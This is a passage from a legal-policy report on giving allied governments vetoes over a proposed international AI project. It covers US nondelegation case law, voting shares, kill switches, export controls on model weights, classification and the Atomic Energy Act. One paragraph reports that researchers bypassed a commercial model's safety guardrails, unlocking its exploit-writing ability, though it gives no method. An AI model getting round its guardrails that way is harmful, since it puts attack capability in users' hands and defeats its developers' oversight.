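The court still allowed agencies to use outsiders for facts and advice. It also accepted that an agency with broad discretion over permits may make its approval depend on another government's decision, if that decision is reasonably connected to the agency's own. In one earlier case, the Fire Island National Seashore gave driving permits only to people who already had a permit from a neighbouring town. In another, the Interior Department required a tribe's approval before granting rights of way across the tribe's land.

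An allied veto would fit these examples best where the ally had a specific stake in the model. If developers had trained it partly on Japanese hospital records, the Energy Department could reasonably require Japan's consent before releasing it. A veto over every release, because any powerful model might affect Japan's security, would be harder to defend. It would let Japan decide nearly everything that Congress had asked the Secretary of Energy to decide, and the FCC lost largely because it had given the states that kind of power.

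In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court was more lenient about advice. The FCC charges telephone carriers to pay for services in rural areas, schools and elsewhere, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement because the projections could not take effect without the FCC's approval, even if, as critics complained, the FCC merely rubber-stamped them. This reasoning helps an agency that routinely follows its allies' advice. It offers little support for a true veto, because an ally's refusal would take effect whether or not the Secretary approved.

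Without new legislation, the safest course is for the Secretary to adopt a policy of seeking allied consent while keeping the power to override a refusal. The Secretary could promise to give written reasons and wait 60 days before any override, which would give allies a strong right of consultation but not a veto.

### A statute that requires consent

Congress can authorise what an agency cannot do on its own, subject to the constitutional rule against delegating legislative power. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court restated the usual test, which is whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle". To meet it, Congress must make clear the general policy officials must pursue and the limits of their authority. It must give more guidance when the power could affect the whole economy than when it concerns a technical detail.

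Statutes rarely fail this test. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground, both in 1935. The power an act gives the Secretary could easily pass, for example if the act allowed the release of models that would advance research without helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

The ally's role is harder to classify. Courts apply a stricter rule to private bodies, which may help an agency only if they remain subordinate to it. An allied government is not private in the ordinary sense, but no American official supervises it.

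Two Supreme Court cases from the 1930s suggest that Congress has more freedom to let an outsider block a rule than impose one. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers could agree on wages and hours with miners and bind the rest of the industry to them. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture require tobacco inspections at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. The Court reasoned that Congress had merely restricted its own regulation. The growers could vote no for any reason, so a pure veto may not need an intelligible principle of its own.

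Congress has given a similar veto to state governors. Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, a tribe can open a casino on certain newly acquired land only if the Secretary of the Interior approves and the governor concurs. Wisconsin's governor blocked a casino in 2001, and a federal appeals court upheld the concurrence requirement in *Lac Courte Oreilles Band v. United States* (2004). In its 1996 memorandum on the separation of powers, the Office of Legal Counsel saw no Appointments Clause problem in requiring the consent of states, tribes or private persons before federal officials act. It noted, however, that giving federal authority to outsiders can raise delegation questions.

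In 1934 Congress let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, after consulting the other American republics "and with their cooperation". The Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). The company had challenged the power given to the President but not the other governments' role, so the case supports an allied veto only indirectly.

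Supporters of a veto might add that courts are more tolerant of delegation in foreign affairs, a view Justice Brett Kavanaugh took in a concurrence in *Consumers' Research*. His position may not help an ally much, because it rests on the President's own constitutional powers, which a foreign government does not share. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Clarence Thomas went further in his dissent in the 2026 tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump*, arguing that the rule against delegation does not apply to foreign commerce. Justice Neil Gorsuch disagreed, finding nothing in Article I of the Constitution that separates true legislative powers from others that Congress may give away (Reason, 2026).

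Congress should in any case expressly authorise the veto by statute. The justices disagreed in the tariff case about whether courts should require clear authorisation from Congress for major presidential decisions in foreign affairs, as Lawfare describes. A general statute on energy research would only weakly support letting allies block American decisions.

### Vetoes over private companies

Courts are more suspicious of outside consent when it determines what people may do with their own property. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a Seattle ordinance let a charity build a larger home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, and no official could review their decision.

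An American AI company could make the same argument if Congress required the Netherlands' consent before the company trained a large model. Its case would be stronger if Dutch companies competed with it. Congress could reduce the risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring the Netherlands to give reasons, and letting the Secretary of Commerce overrule a refusal that did not meet the standard, but each safeguard would make the Dutch veto less certain.

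A railway case suggests that the ally should also have no part in writing the rules. In 2008 Congress told the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to develop performance standards jointly. The D.C. Circuit held in 2013 that this gave too much power to a private company. It distinguished *Currin* because the tobacco growers in that case could only block regulations, whereas Amtrak had an equal part in making them. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the US government, but that reasoning would not apply to a foreign state such as the Netherlands.

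### Does *Chadha* reach a foreign state?

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) is the most famous American decision against a veto. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under a power that Congress had given the Attorney General, but the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by its own resolution. The Supreme Court held the resolution invalid because it altered the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which the House could do only through legislation that passed both houses and went to the President.

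The Court soon struck down a veto exercised by both houses together, because it still bypassed the President. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a law that requires officials to get a congressional committee's approval before they act is as invalid as one that lets the committee cancel their decisions afterwards.

An ally's veto would not have the same defect, because *Chadha* concerns how Congress must act and a foreign government is not part of Congress. The Court was also worried that Congress would keep control of a law after passing it. It showed the same concern in 1991, when it struck down a veto over Washington's airports held by a board of members of Congress, whom it treated as agents of Congress. Congress may therefore be able to give the Netherlands a veto that it could not give one of its own committees.

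Critics could still use part of the Court's reasoning. The Court described legislative action partly by its effect on legal rights, and an ally that vetoed an American company's training licence would affect that company's rights. The Court accepted that executive officials also make decisions that affect rights, but noted that statutes limit their authority and courts can review their actions. A foreign government with an unlimited veto would face neither statutory limits nor court review. This objection is weaker against a veto over the release of a government-owned model, since private companies normally have no right to receive one.

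If a court found an allied veto unlawful, it might strike out only the requirement for allied consent and leave the Secretary of Energy free to release the model. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Chadha*, where it removed the House's veto but left in place the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. Allies could ask Congress to provide that the Secretary's power to release the model would end if a court struck down the consent requirement.

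### Decisions made after a treaty takes effect

A treaty might require allies' consent without giving their later decisions any force in an American court. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (Harvard Law Review, 2012) explains that the members could not agree in advance on how to phase out the pesticide, so they gave themselves the power to grant exemptions collectively.

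For 2005 the members approved 8,942 metric tons of critical uses in the United States, of which up to 7,659 tons could come from new production and consumption and the rest from existing stocks. They also said each country should take account of its available stocks when authorising use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept to the approved figures, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency had ignored the conditions about stocks.

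The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the members' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided this constitutional problem by reading the statute narrowly, so it did not decide whether Congress could make such decisions binding. It also did not have to decide what would happen if the EPA allowed more methyl bromide than the members had approved.

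MacAskill's draft treaty would create a similar problem, because it lets the new organisation change the computing threshold for its training ban and amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote. If the organisation lowered the threshold from 10^27 operations to 10^26, an American company could cite the methyl bromide case to argue that the new figure was not American law. Congress reduced the uncertainty over methyl bromide in 1998 by tying the EPA's phase-out to the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year. An AI statute could likewise fix the threshold, and let the Secretary of Commerce adopt later changes by regulation.

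The same drafting would help with a veto over releases. In the act, Congress could bar the Energy Department from releasing a model unless six founding members consent. A court would then apply Congress's own rule, and the allies' votes would be facts that determined whether officials had met it, much like the growers' votes in *Currin*.

### The dispute over international delegation

Scholars disagree about how much power the United States may give to bodies it does not control. Julian Ku argued in *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000) that such transfers raise serious constitutional problems because they move federal power outside the structure that makes officials answerable. Yoo made a related argument about chemical inspectors, whom American voters could not hold responsible. In *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions*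 (Opinio Juris, 2006), Ku welcomed the methyl bromide decision as potentially important.

McGinnis finds international bodies less transparent and harder to control than American agencies. Undemocratic governments may also influence their decisions. On this account, the Supreme Court was responding to these dangers in *Medellín* when it required something like a clear statement before giving an international court's judgment domestic force. McGinnis insists on a treaty for the same reason.

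Edward Swaine defends such arrangements in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), arguing that they can serve the constitutional aim of dispersing power because they limit what the President and Congress can do alone. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* makes the more practical argument that some global problems require collective action, and that governments may be unable to reach any agreement without delegating later decisions. There is also precedent in the Jay Treaty of 1794, which sent disputes with Britain to joint commissions. The Office of Legal Counsel records that Alexander Hamilton defended the commissions' members as "arbitrators between the two Countries".

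Curtis Bradley's *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) proposes that courts presume an international body's decisions have no direct domestic effect, so those decisions would change American law only after American institutions acted. This compromise would let the United States join international bodies without giving them direct power over its citizens.

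Bradley's approach works well for decisions that require the United States to act, but under it an allied veto would have no force in domestic law. If allies refused to let the Energy Department release a model, the department could release it anyway and break only an international promise. Swaine doubts that the line between domestic and international obligations settles the constitutional question, because international obligations also influence what a government does. McGinnis replies that many foreign actions influence the United States without becoming part of its law.

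The defenders have the better argument about models that the government owns. Congress would be restricting its own agencies, as it often does, and voters would know whom to blame. The critics are more persuasive about private training, because a company could lose the right to do business through a decision that no American official made or could reverse.

### Who could block whom under MacAskill's rule?

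In Forethought's main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, so any four founders can block it.

If the eight allied founders divide their 15% of the equity evenly, four of them have 7.5%. Those four could stop the release of a model even if the United States and every other voter supported it. But the allies could not pass a major decision that the United States opposed, because all the other voters together have at most 48% of the votes.

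The appended draft treaty omits the founders' test, and the allies are much weaker without it. The result then depends on who buys the 23% of equity open to countries, companies and individuals, because only countries get votes. The table assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Who buys the 23% | US share of all votes | What the United States needs to reach two-thirds |
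|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 14.7 more points, which all eight allied founders could supply |
| Countries buy half and companies buy half | 58.8% | 7 more points, which any four allied founders could supply |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | No other votes |

In the table's last row, the United States has 52 of only 77 voting points. That is more than two-thirds, so it could win a vote even if every ally opposed it. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the remaining shares, unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total.

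Even if countries buy all the shares, the eight allied founders would hold only 15%, well short of the one-third needed to block the United States. The other countries would hold 33%, just under one-third, so they would need at least one founder to join them. An administration that sent Congress the appended draft would be asking it to approve a much smaller concession than the one in MacAskill's main proposal. Allies that want a dependable veto should insist on the founders' test.

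### A model release, a new alignment target and a military use

A veto over the release of a model's weights is the easiest to grant. Congress controls how agencies use federal property, and release is a single step that officials can postpone while they negotiate. The veto would be stronger if the international organisation owned the model, because the Energy Department would then have no right to release the weights on its own. In either case, the statute should allow American officials to warn the public about a danger they had found in the model, because withholding the warning could do as much harm as releasing the weights.

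A veto over changes to the alignment target is a harder case. The target is the set of values and limits that developers try to train into a model, and a veto keeps the old ones in force. Suppose testers found that a federal model was helping users design a pathogen, and four allies rejected the proposed fix because they disliked another part of it. The Secretary of Energy would then be responsible for a dangerous model but unable to fix it.

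A veto would also raise a constitutional question about the President's control of the executive branch. When a law limits the executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel asks whether it prevents that branch from carrying out its constitutional functions. A veto over urgent corrections to a model that agencies used every day might do so, though a veto over long-term changes to a research model probably would not. The act could reserve the veto for permanent changes and let American officials suspend the model or make a temporary safety correction without the ally's consent.

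Military use is the hardest case. Forethought's list of major decisions does not mention it, though the decision "when to deploy a model" might include a model's first military use. Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, and the Senate can approve a treaty that bans one. A consent rule would be different because it would leave the United States with a lawful military tool that the President could not use until foreign governments agreed.

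If such a rule limited the country's defence against an attack, the executive branch would almost certainly reject it on the grounds OLC used in 1996 against the bill on United Nations command. Congress could again rely on its express powers over the armed forces. No court has decided whether a statute can make the use of a weapon depend on an ally's consent.

If the international organisation owned the model and had not licensed it to the Pentagon, the President would not have it to use. *Youngstown* suggests that a President could not seize it without authority from Congress, even during a war. But the ruling would do little to protect the allies if American troops already controlled the data centre.

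### A veto exercised by machine

MacAskill's kill switches are meant to guard against a seizure of that kind, but the proposal does not specify whether one founder's leader could use a switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could stop the data centres with less than 2% of the equity, even though it would need three other founders to block a major decision by voting. It could also interrupt routine training that the United States could approve with its own majority.

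A shutdown switch lets its holder stop the project but gives it no legal power to direct it. New Zealand could not use one to make the project train a particular model. It could, however, threaten a shutdown unless the project changed its safety tests, and being able to repeat that threat every week might give it considerable influence. Courts would probably consider the holder's legal power before its bargaining power. An agreement would still be easier to defend if it allowed shutdowns only for stated dangers and limited how long each could last.

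If an ally used a shutdown switch, the location and ownership of the computers would determine who was acting under US law. Japanese law would govern a shutdown in Japan, subject to any immunity the organisation had. A British official who shut down the organisation's computers in the United States could act for Britain or the organisation without holding American authority. But damaging a computer without authorisation is a federal crime, and damage can include making its systems unavailable. The organisation and Congress should therefore expressly authorise the switch.

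Giving a British official a standing power to shut down the Energy Department's own computers would be more legally doubtful, because control over federal property can be part of a federal office. One solution is to let the data centre run only while enough allies renew their approval every 30 days. If Britain refused and too few approvals remained, the computers would stop under a rule that Congress had written and American officials had built into the system, so Britain would have withheld consent without operating federal property.

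The Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain are a useful precedent. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated the missiles while American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads. A launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American, so either government could prevent it. The arrangement did not restrict the President's use of other American missiles, whereas an ally able to switch off the only data centre that could run a model could deny the United States all use of that model.

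Switches at private data centres carry the most legal risk. A contractor could agree to a switch and negotiate compensation for interruptions. But if Congress imposed one on companies that had not agreed, those companies could argue that a foreign government was depriving them of the use of their property without due process.

A dispute over horse racing regulation may affect that argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a law that lets a private authority investigate and punish violations of racing rules, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found the review inadequate, partly because penalties normally take effect before the commission examines them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme against a general challenge, reasoning that the commission could use its rule-making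 power to supervise enforcement more closely. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

An allied kill switch would also take effect before any American official could review its use. Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce to approve each shutdown of a private data centre in advance, with a decision due within an hour in an emergency. An American official would then control the coercive step, but the United States could refuse the shutdown that an ally wanted most.

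## When do export-control and secrecy laws block the transfer of AI models?

As of early December 2026, no export rule specifically targets AI model weights, so a company can usually send an unclassified commercial model to the British or Japanese government without a licence. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026. If the government classifies a model, executive officials must approve its disclosure before allies can receive it. For models containing nuclear weapons data, Congress has set by law what the President may share and with whom.

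### Two export regimes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons, technical data about them and military services. The State Department administers it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which list controlled items in the US Munitions List.

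Under both regimes, sending an item out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Tennessee shows controlled designs to a Japanese colleague, Commerce treats the designs as exported to Japan. Foreign persons include individuals, foreign governments and international organisations. A contractor that gave model weights to MacAskill's proposed organisation could therefore be exporting them even if the weights never left the United States.

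Not every export needs a licence. BIS gives sensitive items a classification number and specifies which destinations require a licence for each. Unlisted items can usually go to allies without a licence, unless BIS has restricted the user or use. The Defense, Energy and State Departments can also review licence applications. The Commerce rules do not cover published technology, including models whose weights anyone can download.

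ITAR is stricter, because anything on the Munitions List generally needs a licence or an exemption, even for export to Britain. A general-purpose model is not on the list, but a model specially designed to guide a missile could be. ITAR also controls defence services, so an American engineer who helped Japan's military adapt a model for a missile might need approval even if no data left the United States.

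Both export-control regimes give officials wide discretion. Congress barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the Munitions List. It also exempted Commerce's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to sue federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their statutory authority, but those claims are harder to win.

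### Does export law bind the government itself?

Congress largely exempted federal agencies from arms export licensing. The Arms Export Control Act requires no licence for exports "by or for" a US agency if they are for official use or carry out a foreign assistance or sales programme that the law authorises and the President controls by other means. The Commerce regulations contain a similar exemption, License Exception GOV, which also covers cooperative programmes with foreign governments and international organisations.

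The official-use exemption would let the Energy Department send a model to its own staff in Tokyo, but it would not cover a copy that Japan could keep and use for its own purposes. To exempt that copy, the department would need to show that it was carrying out a cooperative programme "authorized by law", which means that Congress or the Constitution must already allow the programme.

A contractor has less freedom, because under the Commerce exemption a company supporting a cooperative programme needs written authorisation from the head of the responsible agency or a delegate. The authorisation must identify the items, the recipients and any limits on the transfer. A contract to develop a model for the Energy Department would not satisfy this requirement by itself. The contractor would also remain responsible for releases outside the programme, for example to foreign employees working on its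 other products.

The exemptions remove only the need for an export licence. They do not declassify a model, override a company's ownership of it or authorise an agency to transfer federal property.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The first American export control aimed specifically at model weights appeared in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS reasoned that someone who stole a model's weights could copy them and send them anywhere instantly, so it required a licence to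 export them to any country, including allies.

It then created an exception for companies and other entities in 18 favoured places outside the United States, provided their headquarters, or those of their ultimate parent, were also in a favoured place. The list included all eight allied countries that MacAskill would invite to found his organisation. The rule also did not stop people abroad from using American models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send questions to a model without receiving its weights.

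On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it. But the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it along with classification 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The Commerce Department created an exception for allies and then withdrew it, both without a vote in Congress. An ally that relied on the exception would have had no right to keep it. The withdrawal happened to help allies because it also removed the general licence requirement, but a future administration could restore the requirement without the exception.

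### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a transaction that may not have needed one before. According to Just Security, Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

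Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning to officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. The method gave access to the models' full ability to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official gave a different reason for the order, saying that Anthropic's response to those concerns had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

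Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. The same day, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any order. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

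The first letter had a weak legal basis. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Commerce also relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section supports action against a new technology more directly, but it does not settle whether using a model through an API counts as an export.

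The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that remote access to the model is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

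Commerce's best reply is that giving users access to a model may be almost as good as giving them the weights if they can extract much of its ability through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of the existing model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to make a controlled item. That argument supports a rule about particular answers better than it supports a ban on the models.

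For API access, the critics have the stronger reading of the regulations. Their argument does not extend to transfers of weights, which the Harvard essay accepts are probably releases of technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also describes the authority as unsettled.

The speed of the order matters to allies as much as its legality. The first letter made no exception for friendly governments, although one of them might have been testing the models for its own safety. A federal AI project run by a contractor could face the same kind of order. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless", and Congress could address that criticism by requiring Commerce to state its reasons and notify allied governments before cutting them off. Congress could also direct BIS to use its published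 holding category for newly controlled technologies. Mayer Brown suggests using that category to show every developer which capabilities cause concern.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

The rule that deleted the control on model weights also tightened controls on computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together. A data centre that begins such a service after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point.

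The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. None of MacAskill's founding members is on that list. The rule would therefore pose no general barrier to the plan to put half of the organisation's computing capacity outside the United States, provided the foreign data centres did not also sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

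But the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Under the rule, the Secretary needs neither that official's agreement nor to notify the country concerned. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. Japan, for example, could agree to host a data centre and later need licences to replace the chips.

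The President can also choose which officials handle export controls. Congress gave export powers to the Commerce Department, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its issuance. Allied negotiators therefore cannot assume that the White House will honor a promise from Commerce staff.

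### Classified models

Export licensing controls what private people may send abroad, while classification protects the government's own secrets. The President has much more independent authority over classification than over export licensing. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about the denial of a security clearance, the Supreme Court wrote that the President's authority over classification "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant", but it also recognised that Congress can legislate on the subject.

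Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it, and only if disclosure could be expected to damage national security. Scientific and technological information can qualify. Officials could therefore classify a model that a contractor trained for the Pentagon, but not one that a company developed independently and never put under government control.

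Under 50 U.S.C. § 783, federal employees commit a crime if they knowingly give classified information to a foreign government's representative without authorisation from the President or the head of their department. Congress has therefore left the decision largely to the executive branch.

Officials apply the National Disclosure Policy when deciding whether to share classified military information with foreign governments. An interagency committee led by the Defense Department sets the highest classification level that each country may receive in each category, and officials need the committee's approval to exceed it. Officials must also find that the disclosure serves US foreign policy and military interests, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the United States gains something from sharing. The director of national intelligence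 has separate rules for sharing intelligence.

Security agreements, such as the one the United States signed with Japan in 2007, make that protection binding. They typically require the recipient to use the information only for the agreed purpose, limit access to people with clearances and report any leak. They normally do not require either country to disclose anything. A President can make one without Congress, as with the Italy and Estonia agreements described earlier, and can still refuse to share a particular model under it.

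These agreements also forbid passing information to a third country without the permission of the government that supplied it. In a project with nine members, Britain could not show Germany an American secret without US permission, even though both belong to the project. Likewise, if developers trained a classified model partly on British intelligence, the United States might need Britain's consent before giving the model to Japan. This could give Britain a veto that is not in the project's voting rules. A multilateral agreement should settle in advance who counts as the source of a model trained on several countries' secrets.

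### How the Atomic Energy Act limits sharing

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress itself decided which nuclear secrets the President may share and under what conditions. The 1954 act replaced a stricter 1946 law that had ended most wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it secret, until the government removes it from the category. The act applies to private inventors as well as federal scientists.

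Section 91, which covers hardware, lets the President transfer military reactors, nuclear material and certain non-nuclear parts of weapons to an ally that contributes substantially to mutual defence. It does not authorise giving another country a complete nuclear weapon, which helps explain why American officers kept custody of the warheads on Britain's Thor missiles.

Section 144 deals with information. The U.S. Code divides it by purpose:

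| Part of section 144 | What the United States may share | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Data on civilian reactors, nuclear materials, safety and peaceful uses | No data on the design or fabrication of weapons |
| (b) | Data needed for defence plans, training, judging enemy capabilities and making delivery systems compatible | The recipient must contribute substantially to mutual defence; a regional defence organisation such as NATO can qualify |
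| (c) | Weapons data, or data on military reactors | For weapons data, the recipient must already have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
| (d) | Data needed to control nuclear materials, account for weapons or verify a treaty | Sharing must serve the security of both countries |

Parts (b), (c) and (d) require the President to find that sharing will promote US security without creating an unreasonable risk. That finding does not override the other limits. For example, Japan cannot receive weapons design data under part (c), however trustworthy it is, because it has not developed atomic weapons.

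Cooperation under sections 91 and 144 also needs an agreement that meets section 123. Suppose Britain wants data to improve a warhead. Officials first confirm that the data falls under part (c) and that Britain has made the necessary progress, which it has. The Secretary of Energy then submits a proposed agreement to the President. The agreement must specify the scope and duration of the cooperation, and Britain must guarantee that it will not pass the data on without American consent. If the President approves the agreement and makes the security finding in writing, it goes to Congress.

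Under the U.S. Code, the agreement then goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses. It can take effect after 60 days of continuous session, not counting some long adjournments, unless Congress first enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. Civilian agreements have an additional 30-day consultation period and stricter conditions on nuclear materials. If the President exempts a civilian agreement from a condition, it cannot take effect unless Congress approves it by law. Kerr and Nikitin report that no civilian agreement now in force relied on such an exemption.

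Section 121 of the Atomic Energy Act lets Congress or the Senate make exceptions later. If the act conflicts with an "international arrangement" made after August 1954, the arrangement prevails. The term covers treaties and agreements that Congress has approved, but not ordinary agreements under section 123, so an administration cannot expand its powers merely by negotiating broader terms with Britain.

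A similar statute for AI could let all founding members see safety tests, allow the transfer of civilian model weights to members with adequate security, and forbid the transfer of models designed for nuclear command. Allies would then know which promises a President could lawfully keep, but they would lose flexibility. If Congress wrote its list in 2027, then by 2029 a capability listed as harmless might have proved dangerous, or the help of an excluded ally might have become essential.

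### Submarine cooperation under AUKUS

Under AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia sought nuclear-powered submarines. Its lack of nuclear weapons was not an obstacle under section 144(c), because the requirement of substantial progress applies to weapons data and not to military reactors.

The three governments first agreed to exchange information on naval propulsion, under an agreement that took effect in February 2022 after congressional review. In August 2024 they signed a broader agreement that also covered reactors, equipment and nuclear material, and it took effect in January 2025 after another review. Congress authorised the transfer of up to three American submarines in a separate statute, because the nuclear agreements gave no authority to transfer the vessels.

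Arms export licences were another problem because engineers in the United States, Australia and Britain needed to exchange designs constantly. In December 2023 Congress directed the administration to create an exemption from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) if Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to those of the United States and gave American companies similar treatment. The State Department found in August 2024 that both countries met these conditions, and the exemption began on 1 September. Approved users can now transfer most controlled items within the three countries without a licence. The State Department keeps a list of technologies that the exemption does not cover, and secrecy law still applies.

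AUKUS also covers AI and autonomous systems, so the exemption could help with a military model on the Munitions List. It would not extend to the other founding countries MacAskill proposes. Canada has an older and narrower exemption, while New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would generally need licences or the exemption for US government programmes. Congress could extend the AUKUS approach to them, but it would probably ask first whether their export controls were as strict as those of the US.

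### Could AI information be Restricted Data?

Most AI information falls outside the Atomic Energy Act. A general training method, the design of a data centre or the weights of an ordinary language model do not concern atomic weapons or nuclear material merely because someone could use them in nuclear research. The Energy Department can remove information from the act's Restricted Data category, but it cannot add information that falls outside the statutory definition. Congress would have to amend the act to make frontier model weights secret from the moment they are created.

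Users might be able to extract secret warhead designs from a model trained on them, and anyone with the weights could keep trying indefinitely. Officials would have good reason to treat the whole model as Restricted Data unless they could show that the secrets were unrecoverable. This is a practical concern for the Genesis Mission, whose participants include nuclear weapons laboratories. If the Department of Energy wants to share a model with Japan, it should keep weapons data out of the training set.

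The hardest case is a model trained only on public material that produces a secret design. Because the act covers information regardless of who produces it, the government could argue that the design is Restricted Data as soon as the model generates it. The government made a similar argument in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to reach that far. Even if the model's output were Restricted Data, the government would need a further argument to show that weights containing no recorded secret were too.

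### Encrypted weights in nine capitals

Under MacAskill's plan for divided model weights, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Engineers could arrange this by encrypting the weights with a secret number, *s*, and dividing that number by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They would choose a polynomial with random coefficients:

*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

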